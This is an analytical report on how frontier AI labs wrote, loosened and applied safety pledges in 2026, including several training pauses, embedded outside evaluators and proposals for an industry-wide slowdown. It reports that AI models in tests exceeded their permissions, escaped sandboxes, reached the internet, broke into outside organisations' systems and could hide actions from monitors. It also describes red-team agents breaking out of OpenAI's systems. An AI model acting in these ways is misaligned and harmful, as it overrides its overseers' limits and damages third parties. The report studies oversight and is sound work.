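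Rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions less visibly, through its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff that considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leaders decide, overseen by a board committee. When OpenAI announced the framework, it mentioned the exception for careless rivals but did not say who outside the company would check its judgement. A critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI hadn't worked out its response to Critical models, a gap that became a practical problem in August 2026.

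Google DeepMind's exception is broader. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company argued that some safeguards do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It recommended those safeguards to the whole industry and said that whether it adopted the framework itself might depend on what other developers did. It set no conditions like OpenAI's three, so it could weaken its safeguards to match its rivals' without breaking a promise.

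In its February 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that would "uniquely enable" one of a list of catastrophes, and to withhold any model that would significantly help someone cause one. Once a competitor has released a model that enables the same catastrophe, Meta's model no longer does so uniquely, so the promise to stop development no longer applies, even if Meta hasn't changed its rule. OpenAI based its own criteria partly on Meta's but suggested comparing models with the tools available in 2021, a standard that a rival's later release doesn't change.

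### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone

Anthropic rewrote its policy on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 separated what the company would do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the promise not to train a model without adequate safeguards into the second group, so Anthropic would no longer keep that promise if other developers did not.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what remains. It uses the term "highly capable" for a model that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams in a field such as weapons or AI itself. For now, Anthropic's test is whether the model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. The commitments cover three situations:

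- *Anthropic is ahead.* It has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- *All close competitors are careful.* There is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or soon to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.
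- *A competitor has found a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match the result, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these commitments covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is the dangerous case in the models of AI races. The second condition is also hard to meet because a single careless competitor would break it. If four relevant competitors each independently had an 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all four were careful would be 41%. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

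Anthropic's second commitment is to be careful if the other labs are, which resembles a strategy in an assurance game. But if every lab adopted the same rule, none would have to go first, and they could all remain careless without breaking a promise. The old pledge didn't have this problem because Anthropic said what it would do regardless of its rivals' actions.

Anthropic gives three main reasons for the change, apart from competition. First, it found the thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Results like these didn't persuade other companies or governments to act. Second, American politics had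 turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. RAND had judged that protecting a model against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security services.

The argument about rivals is that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones will set the pace, and the careful company will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Semafor quotes an Anthropic executive who told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Firstpost, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider.

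That argument depends on how rivals respond. In the extension of *Racing to the Precipice* described earlier, a safety rule that binds only the leader makes it lose the race but still makes disaster less likely, because the follower can win without cutting its precautions as far. If the follower would have been just as careless anyway, the leader's absence can only make things worse. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for rivals that ignore it, but much weaker for rivals that are rushing because of it.

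Critics mainly objected to the change itself. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some have concluded no lab's safety promises are worth anything. Others asked why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic couldn't. An Anthropic board member defended the new policy as more flexible than tying the company to the mast like Odysseus. But Odysseus had himself tied up because he knew he would later want to break free. Similarly, a pledge to pause is most useful when competition makes pausing unattractive, so competition is an awkward reason to withdraw it.

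In Anthropic's favour, it withdrew the pledge openly and before the situation it feared had arisen. It could have quietly defined the higher levels so that it was sure to meet them, but it says it rejected that option because it would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also accepted new duties. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it goes ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain that comparison in the report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve. If Anthropic removes important information from the public version of a report that covers highly capable models, an independent expert must review the report.

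The public therefore learns more than it did under the old policy but has less assurance that Anthropic will stop. The company had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors.

### The Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's first pause

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced. OpenAI said the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared systems, reached the internet and got into other organisations' computers. One of these organisations was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that there were four others, which OpenAI didn't name. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible. Fortune (2026) reports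 that OpenAI didn't know about the attack on Hugging Face until a week later and has since deactivated the model.

OpenAI had already held back one model that summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) described a model trained for very long tasks, whose persistence gave it more opportunities to do things nobody wanted. OpenAI's tests hadn't caught these failures before staff began using the model, so the company paused their access and wrote new tests.

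OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident was much wider. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, says the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon allowed code execution again with tighter restrictions, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This was a natural stage to pause because models learn by acting during it, often with tools. OpenAI didn't mention stopping pre-training.

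On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a new model it was testing, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Astra wasn't involved in the July attack. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI paused all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had told the administration voluntarily.

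OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra with tools. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at each step and pass anything suspicious to larger AI systems, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. When OpenAI set traps that imitated the July evaluation, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Astra might behave differently when opportunities to misbehave are less like the ones its trainers had in mind. Still, the results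 suggest that OpenAI used the pause to improve the model's behavior as well as its security.

### Anthropic, Meta and the September pause

Anthropic reacted differently at first. It had disclosed in July that its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. The models hadn't escaped; staff had accidentally given them internet access. On 14 August, the company said that a pause on its most capable models wouldn't be required if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed. OpenAI announced a pause four days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been more cautious in public, and emphasised that neither company was stopping altogether.

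On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed a partial pause of its own in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside testers and, for several weeks, training in the riskier of its simulated environments. This considerably narrows the difference between the two companies, though it doesn't contradict Anthropic's earlier statement, which was about pausing whole models.

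Meta delayed its Muse assistant for safety reasons. In September, Zuckerberg cited that delay when he suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Amodei had called for one in an essay a few days earlier.

OpenAI paused training again in September 2026, and news agencies gave different reasons. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, links the pause to incidents from the summer, when OpenAI's agents found developer keys on an Education Department site and reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere. The company disclosed these incidents on 25 September and announced the pause hours later. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributes the pause to a research model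 that exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access in September.

The dates support Reuters's account. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start at about 20 September, several days before OpenAI disclosed the government incidents.

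During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its own research systems. The agents used previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before resuming. It said it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

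On 28 September, before the pause ended, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was also shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

### The pauses compared

The table leaves out Anthropic's later delay of pre-training, which belongs with the November proposals. "Own account" in the last column means that no outsider is known to have been able to confirm that the work stopped.

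| Company | Dates in 2026 | What stopped | What continued | Trigger | Who could verify it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Before 20 July | Staff access to a model for long tasks | Development of new tests and training methods for it | Unwanted actions that earlier tests had missed | Own account |
| OpenAI | Two weeks after the July incident; announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Some research under new controls; pre-training not mentioned | Hugging Face incident | Own account; outside advisers examined the incident |
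| OpenAI | From 7 August | Work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls | Work on Astra that did | Possible Critical ability in cyberattacks | Own account; outsiders invited to test the model |
| OpenAI | Until 28 August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller runs and evaluations | Incident and Astra's abilities | Own account |
| Anthropic | Several weeks; disclosed 31 August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Other training | Unauthorised access during tests | Own account |
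| Meta | Months, until September | Release of the Muse assistant | Other releases | Safety and security concerns | Own account |
| OpenAI | About 20 September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Existing products; attempts to break out of its own systems | Research model reached the internet | Own account; METR and Redwood Research had reviewed its internal systems earlier |
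| OpenAI | Reported 28 September | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on later versions | Model exceeded its permissions in tests | Own account and press reports |

METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that assess AI risks, came closest to checking any of this. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its public products. In October, The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood hadn't verified the repairs. Checking a pause would require a different kind of access, such as access to records of what OpenAI's chips were doing.

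OpenAI disclosed its first pause, a two-week halt, on 18 August in the past tense, so it was probably over before rivals could respond. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm has a reason to stop because its rival will see the pause and may stop too. A pause that rivals don't know about can make the company's own systems safer, but it can't prompt those rivals to pause too.

### Whether the pauses followed the written rules

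Only the slowdown of 7 August came directly from a company's safety framework. If a model was Critical, OpenAI's rules required it to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI specified stricter controls and halted only the work that didn't meet them. That is a defensible reading of the rules, especially as OpenAI hadn't yet confirmed that Astra was Critical. But OpenAI was writing the standard while the model was already in development, although it had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It still hadn't done so on 18 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI judged its new safeguards good enough, a decision that didn't require outside approval.

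The two halts of reinforcement learning followed incidents, and no rule specifically required them. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the July tests, was rated High. At that level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during large-scale internal use, and for a review if they aren't working as expected. OpenAI had warned of this danger in 2025, saying that models able to get around its enclosures and monitoring could undermine its ability to track every other risk, but it didn't require a training pause if that happened.

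Anthropic's partial pause also went beyond its written rules. The rules' appendix on competitors requires delay only if Anthropic is well ahead or its close competitors are demonstrably careful, and the company didn't claim that either was true. Meta didn't say publicly whether its framework had required it to delay Muse. No company announced that it was lowering its safeguards because of a rival, as OpenAI would have had to do if it had used its exception. All the publicly known changes to safeguards that summer made them stricter.

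The companies stopped more readily after something had visibly gone wrong than the history of their promises would suggest. Anthropic paused some training six months after it gave up its general pledge to pause. This is encouraging about how the companies respond to accidents that they survive and can repair. But pausing after an accident offers much less protection against a disaster that gives no warning, which capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

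A pause after an incident also ends when the company decides that it has fixed the problem. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's August pause for this reason, arguing that pacing means giving yourself enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment inside a lab would affect how long companies gave themselves. OpenAI's experience supports him, since it restarted its largest run on 28 August and another research model got onto the internet about three weeks later.

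No government imposed any of these pauses. President Trump said in late September that America was far ahead of China and so wouldn't be "putting on brakes". OpenAI said it expected to have to pause again as new problems emerged, according to the Los Angeles Times.

### What the pauses cost and whether rivals gained

OpenAI said that its new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Its clearest figure was an estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves about 17% less computing power for running those models. Unlike the pauses, this reduction lasts as long as the monitoring does.

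The lost time was modest. Even if the two-week and 11-day halts had stopped all progress, the loss would have been 25 days, about 12% of the average seven-month gap between American and Chinese models. The real loss was probably smaller, because neither halt clearly stopped pre-training and OpenAI's researchers could still plan experiments and study results. However, the delays to Astra and the largest run lasted longer than the two-week halt.

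The pause may also have helped OpenAI keep its researchers. Several people responsible for safety had recently left, including the head of safety systems, and Freedman argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. Meta and others offer enormous sums for experienced staff, so keeping them could be worth losing a few weeks of training.

Rivals may have gained a little, but the rankings don't show a lasting effect. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI on the Intelligence Index was five points in mid-October and one point on 27 October, but the index was revised that month, so the two figures are hard to compare. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 but went without an upgrade only until it released GPT-6.2 in November.

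Anthropic's lead is also hard to attribute to the pauses. The model that led in October must have come largely from work done before OpenAI's September halt, and Anthropic had interrupted some of its own training in the summer. A fair test would compare OpenAI's progress with what it would have achieved without stopping, and only OpenAI has the data to attempt that. Its leaders have complained that the September pause put the company at a competitive disadvantage, but they haven't published an estimate of its size.

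## Employees and chief executives ask for a slower pace, July to October 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each held back some of their work in the summer and autumn of 2026, acting alone and unable to count on rivals to follow. Over the same months, people at these companies began asking for a slowdown that would apply to everyone. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs asked the US government to help develop the means for such a slowdown. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called on the whole industry to slow down, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind soon agreed, though President Trump did not.

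### The employees' statement

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control them. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time". But each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the technical and governance tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop those tools.

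They asked for much less than the signatories of the 2023 letter, who wanted labs to stop their largest training runs immediately. Senior people from rival companies probably signed in part because developing the tools for a slowdown doesn't put any lab behind. The request also fits the assurance game, in which developers would like to stop but can't be sure that the others will. But the 2026 signatories didn't specify any of the tools or say who would decide when to use them.

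Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed, counted about 1,337 signatories in his newsletter, and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines, and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, were working at two different competitors when they signed. Sutskever and Dario Amodei, who also signed, were running frontier labs, whereas no head of a leading lab had signed the 2023 pause letter.

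About 100 signatories added comments in a personal capacity, and they didn't all want the same thing. Sutskever wrote that the plan works only if it is international, and that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman of Thinking Machines signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. He wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI went beyond asking for an option and wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race.

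### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

One of the signatories, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published a longer warning on 6 September in an essay, "An Alien Mind". Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, discussed the essay alongside OpenAI's claim that its AI agents now do three days of work for every day of work by its human researchers.

Pachocki argued that AI is "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step many times with enormous computing power, and the result is a complex system that they can't assume works on human principles, according to The Tribune's *‘No one ready for consequences of AI's rapid rise’*. One way to supervise such a system is to read the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki said this is becoming less reliable because models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversation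 and tool use, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can think well without writing anything down as pre-training gets stronger.

OpenAI's chief scientist concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Mint's *OpenAI chief scientist warns future AI could manipulate, bargain with or blackmail*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI* reports that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace until the labs had shared safety standards. According to *An Alien Mind* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, the chief scientist also held that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary, but couldn't solve the problem alone, so governments would have to coordinate and enforce formal limits.

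Huxiu's Chinese commentary *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026) ("We mustn't let Silicon Valley's talk of an AI brake scare us") found two contradictions in Pachocki's essay. He wanted an automated AI researcher to work on alignment, which the commentary said meant using a system people don't understand to solve the problem of not understanding it. He also wrote that the strongest reason to continue quickly was to build defences against other AI. The commentary argued that someone who says both that he must be the fastest and that everyone should slow down can act only on the first claim.

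The first objection also applies to OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan. People can sometimes check an answer they couldn't have found, so the objection isn't fatal, but it gets stronger as answers become harder to check. The second objection is a strong argument against relying on each lab to slow down voluntarily. A shared limit would partly answer it, because the AI that defenders are preparing for would also advance more slowly.

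### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting to slow the improvement of AI models. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He accepted that the agents had done little damage, but worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

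He gave no calculation for this forecast. It assumes that capability keeps rising while misalignment stays about as bad, which might not happen. The evidence from OpenAI's later models is mixed, since Astra behaved better in the company's own tests but its planned successor exceeded its permissions. Amodei also pointed out that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, so he didn't think other companies could dismiss the attack as OpenAI's failure.

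As recently as January, he had called substantially slowing AI untenable. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have done little with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models, he wrote, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

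This is a good argument about laboratory research but a weaker one about institutions, because the signatories of the 2023 letter also wanted shared safety rules, outside audits and new regulators. Work on those could have started with the models that existed in 2023, and three years later Amodei was asking for some of the same things.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wanted labs to use the extra time to run their operations more carefully, improve alignment, learn to interpret what happens inside models, and test them for longer.

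### The three steps

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments needn't take strictly in order:

- *Embedded evaluators.* Each frontier lab gives a team of outside assessors continuous access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever other labs did.
- *Coordination among democracies.* Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
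- *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Labs could carry out the second step through checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer continued. Labs could also limit the computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, or the use of AI to improve AI.

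*Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express describes four levels within the third step, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. The third level is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei modelled on the SALT agreements on nuclear missiles. The writer objects that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre training a successor model looks from the outside like one answering users' questions. In 1963, governments banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where they couldn't reliably detect them from a distance. An AI treaty might likewise cover only what outsiders can see.

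The writer in The New Indian Express also sees a conflict between slowing down and staying ahead. Amodei again asked for limits on chips and distillation, and for better protection against model theft, so that China couldn't use an American slowdown to overtake. Roussel and colleagues model this situation, in which the leader pauses while the weaker state races to catch up. The writer says the race ends when the weaker state becomes more worried about catastrophe, rather than when it has fewer chips.

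America's lead of about seven months also limits how much time the second step can gain without the third. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two. For that, either America would need a longer lead, which his export controls might provide, or China would have to slow down too.

### How embedded evaluators would check promises

An outside tester with access only to a finished model can test what it does, but can't tell whether its developer is secretly training a stronger one. An evaluator embedded in the lab could compare the company's promises with its records of training runs, inspect partly trained models, and ask engineers what they are working on. Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to. He called this the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down.

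He cited banking as a precedent, because some regulators station supervisors inside banks. US law entitles these supervisors to see a bank's records, and the bank can't choose its supervisors or ask them to leave. An embedded evaluator at an AI lab, by contrast, is there at the lab's invitation. Even with their legal powers, the examiners inside the largest American banks didn't prevent the 2008 financial crisis.

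Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company, through its AI business Faculty. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each side expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for now, but thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* adds that the companies were still working out the details.

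On the day of that announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They asked that no evaluator be owned by a frontier lab, have other significant business with one, or receive payment that depends on its findings. Accenture earns money by helping companies and governments use AI, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

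METR, a non-profit, joined Anthropic on 15 October on terms closer to what Amodei had described. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff got company computers, office space and access comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

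OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo looks for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce reviews OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training.

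The table compares three of the arrangements. The first is the summer pilot in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. The pilot's terms come from CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and the terms of Apollo's arrangement come mainly from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Arrangement | People | Access | Publication |
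| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher from each, accompanied on site | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and they couldn't disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, from 15 October | Six | Internal tools and systems; Anthropic encourages staff to share information | No prior approval; Anthropic can redact narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute the redactions |
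| Apollo at OpenAI, agreed 16 November | Six for four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The assessors must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list.

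That is less than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations really seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. Korbak knew the subject well because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack, but he also had a grievance.

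Companies restrict access because they worry, with reason, that evaluators could take valuable information to rivals. In a close race, a single good training method may be worth months of work. But evaluators who see only selected records can't confirm that the others are in order.

Staff numbers also limit what evaluators can check. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier lab and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. He gives no figures, but this seems likely if they try to cover everything, though they could probably check a few specific promises.

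### Measuring the pace from inside

In a separate 11-week review, METR used its access to study how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the main result, published on 5 November. Since October 2025, the models' scores on a combined scale of many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself and was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused it. Employees using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, a much larger effect than the test scores suggest.

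If the estimate is right, a year of progress at the new pace would take nearly two years at the old one. Returning to the earlier pace would delay that progress by about 11 months, close to the lower end of what Amodei wanted. This would also explain his remark that progress would still seem fast.

METR's estimate is a partial answer to the objection that nobody can measure the speed of self-improvement, but it is too imprecise for enforcing a strict limit. If labs agreed not to exceed twice the old pace, an estimate of 1.5 to 2.8 times that pace wouldn't show whether Anthropic had complied. Developers could also train models to do well on the chosen tests.

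ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who admitted that the company had redacted a lot and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show others how to go faster. His argument is plausible, but the redactions mean that the public and rival labs have to trust METR on the question that matters most for a slowdown.

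METR's results show that Amodei was asking for restraint while his own company, Anthropic, was accelerating. Most of the period METR measured came before his essay, so the results don't show whether Anthropic slowed down afterwards.

### How other companies replied

Altman wrote on the day of the essay that he agreed about pacing frontier AI development and that OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks. He said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, and that safety concerns would delay its stock market listing. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after the calls for a slowdown. Investors were in effect penalising restraint, even though the two companies agreed on it.

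Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. Hassabis's support was consistent with his remark in January that he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined.

Elon Musk also endorsed Amodei's call, but thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, opposed an industry-wide slowdown and said that a company without confidence in a product's safety should not release it.

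Holding back releases would reduce misuse by customers, but it would do little to address either of Amodei's concerns. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack had never been on sale, and labs could still use unreleased models in their research.

Mark Zuckerberg, who didn't think a general slowdown was necessary, proposed spending most computing power on serving users. A lab could do this without an agreement with anyone, and it would leave a smaller share for training. The amount used for training could still grow, however, if the lab's total computing power grew. For example, a lab that doubled its computing power and cut the share for research and training from 60% to 40% would still have a third more for them.

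### Incumbents, open models and China

Some critics think the established companies would benefit most. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that new rules would be too expensive for start-ups, and that METR has personal ties to Anthropic. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Dario Amodei's sister. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against letting a few organisations control oversight.

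Amodei wanted regulation to apply to frontier companies, so most start-ups would be exempt. The rules could still protect the leading labs from their most serious challengers, which would become subject to them just as they were about to compete. The leading labs' potential profit is a reason to want someone else to write the rules, though not to reject a safety rule that works.

The American Conservative suggests that open-weight models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. A slowdown that exempted open-weight developers could let them catch up, and customers would then have less reason to pay for closed models. If the slowdown covered those developers too, evaluators could monitor the original training run but not what thousands of users later did with the weights. Supporters of open models can reasonably fear that governments would then restrict the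 publication of weights.

Chinese critics applied the argument about incumbents to China. The Huxiu commentator wrote that for those behind, slowing down means never catching up, and that international standards and audits would turn the current ranking into law. This is true if everyone slows by the same proportion. Under a fixed ceiling on capability, however, Chinese labs could continue until they reached it, and the ceiling would at first restrict almost only the American labs. China would have more reason to accept a ceiling than a limit on the pace of development combined with export controls.

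### Why antitrust law gets in the way

Rival companies that agree to slow down may be breaking the law. The American law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains the problem under the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts apply one of two tests:

- Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning that a court doesn't ask whether they did any good. These include fixing prices, dividing up markets and restricting output with no other purpose.
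- For others, courts apply the *rule of reason* and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm.

A promise by several labs to improve their models more slowly looks like a restriction of output. If a court saw it as nothing more than that, Holland & Knight think a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from an engineers' society that had stopped its members from competing on price. The society had argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous construction.

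Holland & Knight contrast a promise to slow capability development collectively with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each lab sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally but much less useful in a race, because it gives no lab any assurance that the others will slow down.

A company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals, so Amodei's first step largely avoids the antitrust problem. For the second, he asked in a footnote for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research projects partial protection, but it wasn't designed to let competitors agree to do less. Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue, customers and state governments could still sue.

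An adequate exemption would therefore probably have to come from Congress and protect the companies from private lawsuits. It could name the subjects on which labs may agree, such as the size of training runs or the use of automated researchers, and exclude prices, pay and hiring. An agency could approve and publish each agreement, which would ease some of the worry about a cartel. Alternatively, Congress could set the limit itself, since labs that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. A law would also bind labs unwilling to cooperate, which is why Amodei considered regulation the most effective method. He still thought companies should start on voluntary standards because legislation takes time.

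### The response from Washington and Beijing

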